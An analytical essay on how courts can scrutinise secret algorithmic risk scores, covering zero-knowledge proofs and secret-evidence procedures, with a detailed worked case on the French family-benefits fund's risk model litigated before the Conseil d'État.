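A **zero-knowledge proof** allows the owner of a model to prove a statement about it without revealing anything else. For one household's score, the statement could be that there is a model *m* and a random number *r* for which

*c* = *H*(*m*, *r*) and *m*(*x*) = *y*

Here *c* is the published commitment, *x* the household's data and *y* its score. The owner's computer produces a small file that anyone with the right program can check. If the check succeeds, the committed model gives that score for that data. An owner who invented the score or used another model would have only a negligible chance of passing the check.

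The owner can also prove that the model passed a test, for example that it gave the right answer for at least 4,000 of 5,000 files, or that its false alarm rates for men and women differed by less than one percentage point on those files.

The time a proof takes depends heavily on the size of the model. In 2020 Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues proved the accuracy of a decision tree with 1,029 nodes on 5,000 files with 54 variables. Producing the proof took 250 seconds and checking it took about 16. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues presented zkLLM, which needed up to 15 minutes to prove one calculation by a language model with 13 billion parameters. The model does that calculation in seconds or less. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 200,000 households would keep one machine busy for more than five years. An office could produce them only for disputed cases and a random sample. These methods are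 getting faster, so anyone planning to use one will need current figures.

A proof about a result does not show that the data were true or give the person reasons. The household with the departed lodger could therefore receive a valid proof of a wrong score. A proof about a test is only as informative as the test. If the owner knew the 5,000 files beforehand, it could have trained the model to memorise the answers, so it should publish the commitment before an independent person draws the files. The outcomes must also come partly from random checks, or the proof will repeat the bias of past selection.

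Zero-knowledge proofs are most useful where many people need assurance that one secret model treated them all alike. They could also help a court assess necessity if the office commits to several models and proves how each performs on the same new files. In a single lawsuit about a points table, showing the table to an expert is much cheaper. No reported judgment appears to rest on such a proof yet. A judge would also need an expert to confirm that the statement proved is the one in dispute.

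### Evidence that the affected person cannot see

The main objection to all these arrangements is that a claimant cannot answer evidence they have not seen. A court expert may overlook something the claimant would have noticed, and a judge who hears only the expert and the office may accept a weak explanation.

Courts have dealt with this problem in security cases. *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009) concerned control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. Security-cleared lawyers could see the secret evidence on the suspects' behalf, but the House of Lords held that the suspects themselves still had to learn enough about the allegations to give those lawyers effective instructions. Warthon reads the EU ruling on airline passengers similarly, as requiring that the people concerned can examine the evidence themselves.

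The household must see which facts about it raised its score and by how much, or it cannot point out errors, such as a lodger who is still counted after moving out. It loses much less if only experts see the model's remaining parameters, provided that it can read the test results, its own expert can propose further tests, and someone on its side can question the court's expert.

The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets offers a workable procedure. In disputes about stolen secrets, a court may limit who sees the evidence, but it must give access to at least one person from each side and to their lawyers. The directive does not cover challenges to public decisions, but a judge could limit access in the same way if the court's procedural rules allow it.

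Sometimes even this will fail, because the supplier refuses any inspection or because explaining a single score would reveal the whole model. The judge should then not allow the office to rely on the model's accuracy. The judge can follow the Houston ruling and overturn the policy while keeping the model secret.

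## A worked case: the French family-benefits risk score

France's national family benefits fund (Caisse nationale des allocations familiales, or Cnaf) pays 13.8 million households. It gives each a risk score every month, which helps its local offices decide whom to check. On 15 January 2026 the fund published the code of its new model while it was defending the scoring before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court (case 498440).

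The dispute began in 2022, when the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net asked for the code. France's commission on access to administrative documents advised that the fund had to release superseded versions. The fund handed over its 2010 and 2014 models with some variables hidden, but kept the current one secret. In July 2024, La Quadrature and 14 other organisations asked the fund to stop scoring people. The fund did not reply, which French law treats as a refusal. That October, their lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, filed an application, *Requête introductive d'instance*, asking the court to annul the refusal.

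The fund was using a model built in 2018 when it refused, but the published code is for the model that replaced it. The claimants asked for the 2018 model on 28 January 2026 and had received no answer two days later, according to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en observations*. They want the court to annul the 2024 refusal or, failing that, to repeal it from January 2026 because of the new model. The published code is therefore directly relevant only to the second request. Solidaires, a trade union federation that supports the claimants, expected a hearing in spring 2026. No ruling or referral to the EU Court of Justice appears to have been published by early December.

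### How the model calculates a score

Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) defines the target as an overpayment of at least €600 that has lasted at least six months. To learn what predicts one, the fund used 12,000 files that its staff had checked at random, covering October 2021 to March 2023. Of these, 18% were in the target. The fund then fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a household and turns the sum into a probability:

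*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b₀* + *b₁x₁* + … + *bₙxₙ*))

The weights are easier to read as odds ratios. The odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), so a risk of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Each fact multiplies the odds by its odds ratio, which is *e* raised to the power of the fact's weight. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises the odds from 1/19 to 1.5/19, and the risk from 5% to about 7.3%.

The score uses two such formulas because France has changed how people declare their income. Five local funds began prefilling the quarterly declarations in October 2024 and the rest followed in March 2025, which should prevent many mistakes. Model 1, which has 17 variables, covers the months before the change, and model 2, which has 11, covers the months after it. The final score weights the two by how many of the past 24 months each covers, so model 1 will drop out of the score in March 2027.

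The fund published four programs. The first calculates the model 1 score, the second looks for corrections that people made to prefilled income, the third calculates the model 2 score, and the fourth combines the two scores. These are some of the odds ratios:

| Fact about the household | Model 1 | Model 2 | Share of such files in the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both partners work | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8% |
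| One partner has no job | 1.3 | 1.3 | 29% |
| A child over 19 lives there | 1.5 | 2.1 | 32% |
| Benefits average €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 | 21% |
| In-work benefit averages under €150 a month | 1.2 | 1.5 | 22% |
| In-work benefit averages over €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 | 42% |
| Income is at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4% |
| A guardian manages the file | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6% |
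| Repeated downward corrections of prefilled income | not used | 2.9 | 48% |

Take a couple who both work and receive less than €150 a month in in-work benefit (*prime d'activité*) and less than €200 in total. Suppose their risk is 5% under both models. The note does not list the constant *b₀*, so the starting risk has to be assumed. One partner then stops working, their in-work benefit rises above €250, and everything else in the formula stays the same. Under model 1 their odds are multiplied by

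(1.3 / 0.8) × (2.7 / 1.2) × 1.5 ≈ 5.5

and their risk rises to 22.4%. Under model 2 the multiplier is about 5.1 and the risk 21.1%. If the fund scores them in September 2026, model 1 covers six of the past 24 months in most of France, so the combined score is about 21.4%. The couple may have declared everything correctly.

Odds ratios are easy to misread. Cnaf itself writes that repeated downward corrections raise the score by a factor of 2.9, when they raise the odds by that factor. A score of 5% rises to 13%, but a score of 50% rises only to 74%.

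An odds ratio also holds all the other variables constant, which can hide what a fact means in practice. Students who tell the fund that they are keeping their room over the summer have an odds ratio of 1.8 in model 1, yet only 17% of them were in the target, a slightly lower share than among everyone else.

A variable's label can also mislead a reader who sees only the fund's summary diagram. The diagram lists maintenance payments from a former partner as increasing risk, but the detailed table gives 1.9 both to households that declared such payments and to households that declared receiving none. Only households to which the question did not apply get 1. The variable therefore seems to mark people who have to file quarterly declarations, whatever their arrangements with a former partner.

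### Legal basis and aim

The claimants argue that the scoring has no legal basis. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, no written act introduced it, and its existence has to be inferred from the fund's notices and letters. They also rely on Article 22 of the GDPR. French law allows some automated administrative decisions, but the claimants say that a score is only a preparatory step in French law but already a "decision" in EU law. If so, the French exception does not cover it. The fund replies that its staff decide whom to check.

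The parties also disagree about the score's aim. In Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en réplique*, filed in December 2025, the claimants object that the fund defends the score as a way to fight fraud, although its purpose is to find overpayments. They say that fighting benefit fraud has constitutional status in France, unlike looking for overpayments.

The fund's own note largely supports their account of the facts. According to the note, all checks are meant to find errors in declarations, except in cases selected by a special fraud unit. In 2024, 7% of the checks prompted by the score found fraud. The fund therefore has to justify the scoring by the overpayments it finds and can count fraud detection only as a by-product.

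### Suitability: high hit rates without a baseline

The new model avoids two common faults. It was trained on randomly chosen files, so it does not reproduce the habits of earlier inspectors, and its target matches what the fund says it is looking for. The fund will also keep the weights fixed for several years, so the results of its checks cannot feed back into the score.

The 2.9 for downward corrections is doubtful. It applies to people who at least twice reduced their prefilled income by more than €150 a month on average, when no specialist had reviewed the change. But the random checks ended in March 2023, before anyone had a prefilled form to correct, so the fund must have estimated the effect from gaps between what people declared at the time and what employers had reported. Someone who leaves out part of a salary on a blank form may be quite different from someone who changes a prefilled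 figure, perhaps because the employer reported it wrongly.

Cnaf gives no hit rate for the new model. It plans to compare the model with a random draw and with a simple rule that selects the households receiving the most money, but the note contains no results. For the 2018 model, the claimants compiled figures from the fund's annual reports and letters. The averages below are calculated from their totals.

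| Type of check | Number (2021) | Overpayments found (2021) | Average per check | Share finding an overpayment (2019) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits prompted by the score | 88,196 | €143.8 million | €1,631 | 60.2% |
| Other visits | 39,682 | €146 million | €3,679 | not given |
| Document checks prompted by the score | 165,962 | €76.0 million | €458 | 26% |
| Other document checks | about 3.7 million | about €369 million | about €99 | 47% for annual income comparisons |

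The fund had told the documents commission that the score accounted for 6% of these checks but almost 25% of the overpayments found. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh answers that this comparison combines visits with document checks. Visits find more money, and the score prompts a large share of them. Among visits alone, those prompted by other methods recover more than twice as much per check as those prompted by the score.

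That criticism of the fund's figure is fair, but the claimants' table also contains evidence against them. Document checks prompted by the score found more than four times as much per check as other document checks. The claimants call the 60.2% hit rate for visits prompted by the score barely better than the 55% average, but that average includes those same visits. If the score prompted 69% of visits in 2019, as it did in 2021, the other visits found an overpayment only about 43% of the time.

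None of this shows how the score compares with random selection. Many of the other checks start from an inconsistency or a report from a partner organisation, so staff already had a reason to look. Dividing the 60.2% by the 18% from the random sample would not give the score's lift over random selection either, because the 60.2% counts overpayments of any size and the 18% counts only large, lasting ones.

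Inspectors may also have raised the hit rates for high scores by putting more effort into those cases. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh quotes a study that the fund commissioned from the sociologist Vincent Dubois, in which inspectors tended to treat selection by the score as a presumption of fraud. A deferential court would very probably accept that the 2018 model served its purpose. A court that wanted proof would need the fund to count the same kind of overpayment in both groups.

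### Necessity: the fund's staff shortage and the random alternative

The claimants say that whoever processes personal data must prove that the processing works. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh cites Article 6(2) of the GDPR for this, although the duty to demonstrate compliance is in Article 5(2). The claimants also rely on *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (2021), in which the EU Court of Justice held that processing is not necessary if other, less intrusive means can reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively. As alternatives, they propose random checks and criteria that staff draw up from known patterns of serious fraud. They do not estimate how many overpayments either method would find.

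The fund's justification also contains few figures. Cnaf says the score is necessary because it has limited staff. Limited staff is a reason to target checks, but it does not explain why the fund needs these 17 variables. The fund adds that random selection would lead to more checks on households with no income, which the score tends not to select. This is true, but those households would then face the same chance of a check as everybody else, which is hard to describe as a greater burden on them in particular.

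The fund's ethics committee took the idea of random checks more seriously. Minutes of a working group in November, published by Cnaf (2025), note that the Council of Europe has urged states since 2017 to abandon targeting models. That would mean preferring random selection, or at least justifying targeting very rigorously. According to the minutes, the fund will find it difficult to avoid a debate about random checks.

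The fund's published table allows a rough test of an even simpler rule. In the random sample, 42% of households with more than €250 a month in in-work benefit were in the target, a lift of 2.3 from a single variable. They made up 7% of files, or nearly a million households. In 2024 the score prompted 166,000 checks. At the rates in the sample, the same number of checks would have found

| Selection | Expected large overpayments in 166,000 checks |
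| --- | --- |
| Random draw from all households | about 30,000 |
| Random draw from households with over €250 in in-work benefit | about 70,000 |
| The fund's model | not published |

The simple rule intrudes less on privacy than the full model because it needs no data about children or partners beyond what the fund already uses to pay the benefit. But it is worse for equality because it would aim every check at low-paid workers. Prefilled declarations have probably also lowered the 42% figure. The rule is mainly useful as a benchmark for the full model. If the full model finds a large overpayment in 45% of its checks, the other variables add very little, and if it finds one in 70%, they add a lot.

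A judge cannot tell from the code which is the case. The fund says it tried to keep the number of variables low, considered other targets and tested several age limits for children, but it does not say how well the rejected versions performed.

### Fair balance: who gets checked

In 2021 the score prompted 254,158 checks among 13.66 million households, about 1.9% of them. By 2024 the number of checks had fallen to 166,000. It may rise again, because prefilled forms have made some other checks obsolete and the fund expects to move staff from those to checks prompted by the score. From March 2026, however, the fund leaves at least 24 months between two such checks of the same household, up from 12 or 18.

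The average of 1.9% hides how concentrated the checks are. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh quotes the working group's minutes as saying that staff check files in the top 1% of scores almost exhaustively. That is about 138,000 households. A table from the fund's own defence, which the claimants quote in their December brief, gives a different impression:

| Score | Checked within 12 months |
| --- | --- |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 28% |
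| 0.7 to 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 63% |

The fund takes the remaining 37% in the last row as proof that its staff decide for themselves. The claimants object that the table mixes local offices with different cut-offs and different kinds of check. The minimum interval between checks may also explain some of the 37%, because a household with a high score may have been checked too recently to be checked again.

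The difference matters for Article 22 because the SCHUFA judgment concerned a score that determined the outcome in almost all cases. The claimants also argue that if the score had no significant influence on who is checked, it would be useless and therefore unnecessary. But a score can influence staff enough to be useful without deciding nearly every case.

The court also needs to know how intrusive the checks were, but Cnaf's figures for on-site checks are inconsistent. The fund writes that a third of the 166,000 checks in 2024 took place on site, which would be about 55,000. It also writes that these on-site checks made up 46% of the 91,000 carried out that year, which would be about 42,000. The fund argued in court that a check merely obliges people to answer an inspector's requests. The Defender of Rights, an independent authority that deals with discrimination, called checks a source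 of anxiety and an intrusion into private life.

### The internal study

In October 2025 the fund's statistics department compared the households with the highest scores with all recipients. The fund gave the study to its ethics committee, on which some of the claimants sit. Cnaf's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025) lists members from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and Changer de Cap, both parties to the case. The claimants then submitted the study to the court. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh quotes these figures for the 2018 model:

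| Household | Share of all recipients | Share of the top 5% of scores | Share of checks prompted by the score, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single parent | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Single mother | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| Receives minimum income (RSA) | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Receives three or more benefits | 19% | 49% | 54% |
| One adult, foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Two adults, both French | 29% | 16% | 17% |

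According to these figures, a single-parent household was about five times as likely as another household to be checked because of its score. The fund could answer that single parents are overpaid more often. But if the model had the same precision and recall for both groups, single parents' rate of large overpayments would also have to be five times as high. With an overall rate of 18%, that means about 55% for single parents and 11% for everyone else. No group in the fund's published table reaches 55%.

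This is only a rough check because the periods do not match exactly, but it suggests that the 2018 model either caught a larger share of single parents' overpayments or was wrong about single parents more often. The second explanation would weigh much more heavily against the fund.

According to the claimants, the fund objected in its January brief that its own study was neither reliable nor significant. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh replies that the study covers every recipient in 2024, so sampling error cannot explain the differences. He adds that the top 5% of scores includes nearly everyone whom the score exposes to a check. Both replies are sound. Every over-represented group in the table makes up an even larger share of actual checks than of the top 5%. But the study does not measure how many of the people checked had been paid correctly, which limits it more than any doubt about its reliability.

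There is less evidence about the new model. The January filing says that the same kinds of household are over-represented, including single mothers and couples with a foreign partner, but gives no percentages. It names an income band of up to one minimum wage, whereas the December filing names one between one and two times the minimum wage. The two filings may be describing different models, so the judges have good reason to read the study itself.

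French anti-discrimination law shifts the burden of proof once the facts suggest discrimination. The fund argues that this rule does not help organisations that represent no identified victim, and the claimants want the EU Court of Justice to settle the point if the Conseil d'État has doubts. The Defender of Rights concluded in October 2025 that the fund had not shown that checking protected groups more heavily was necessary and appropriate. The claimants also present this as a finding that the fund had no legitimate aim, but the passage they quote describes the fund's aims as legitimate.

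The claimants need only the published odds ratios for their claim that the new model directly discriminates. They argue that the model treats people less favourably wherever a protected characteristic has an odds ratio above 1, and they point to children over 19, partners without work and low income. Cnaf says it removed all variables matching the legally protected criteria, except those about economic situation, but it also writes that it kept some variables about household members' ages where benefit rules could explain a link. In court it argued that such facts are essential for calculating benefits. The claimants answer that needing a fact to pay someone does not justify using it to choose whom to inspect.

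### Which evidence answers which question

The published programs are in places more accurate than the fund's own explanation. For example, the note lists "at least one student child" as a risk factor, and only the code shows that the child must be over 16, as Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh points out. But several of the questions that matter most under the proportionality test remain unanswered.

| Question | Where the answer is |
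| --- | --- |
| Which facts raise a score, and by how much? | Published code |
| Does the new model use sex, address or nationality directly? | Published code: no |
| What would this household score if one fact were corrected? | Published code, with the household's data |
| Which groups get the highest scores? | Internal study |
| Whom did staff check because of the 2018 score? | Internal study |
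| Does the model find more large overpayments than random checks? | Neither |
| Would a model without family data do nearly as well? | Neither |
| How many correctly paid households in each group does the fund check? | Neither |
| When staff pass over a high score, are they right? | Neither |

The fund could answer most of the last four questions without new inspections. It checks 6,000 random files every year to estimate errors across all its payments. The surveys done after the 12,000 training files were collected were not used to build the model, so they can test it fairly. An expert would run the published code on them and count the large overpayments among the highest-scoring files, then repeat the count for a model without family data and for each group of households.

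The top 5% of one survey contains 300 files, enough to measure a hit rate of about 50% to within six percentage points. Two surveys would narrow the margin to four points. The top 1%, which staff check almost exhaustively, contains only 60 files per survey, so the fund would have to add the results of its actual checks. Only the last question also requires a sample of the high-scoring files that inspectors chose not to check.

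The Conseil d'État can order the disclosure of such figures. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh asks it to order the release of the 2018 model and cites *Barel* (1954), under which judges may treat a claimant's allegations as established if the authority does not comply. The claimants' request covers the code and the odds ratios but does not mention the survey results, which would help the judges more in assessing suitability and necessity.
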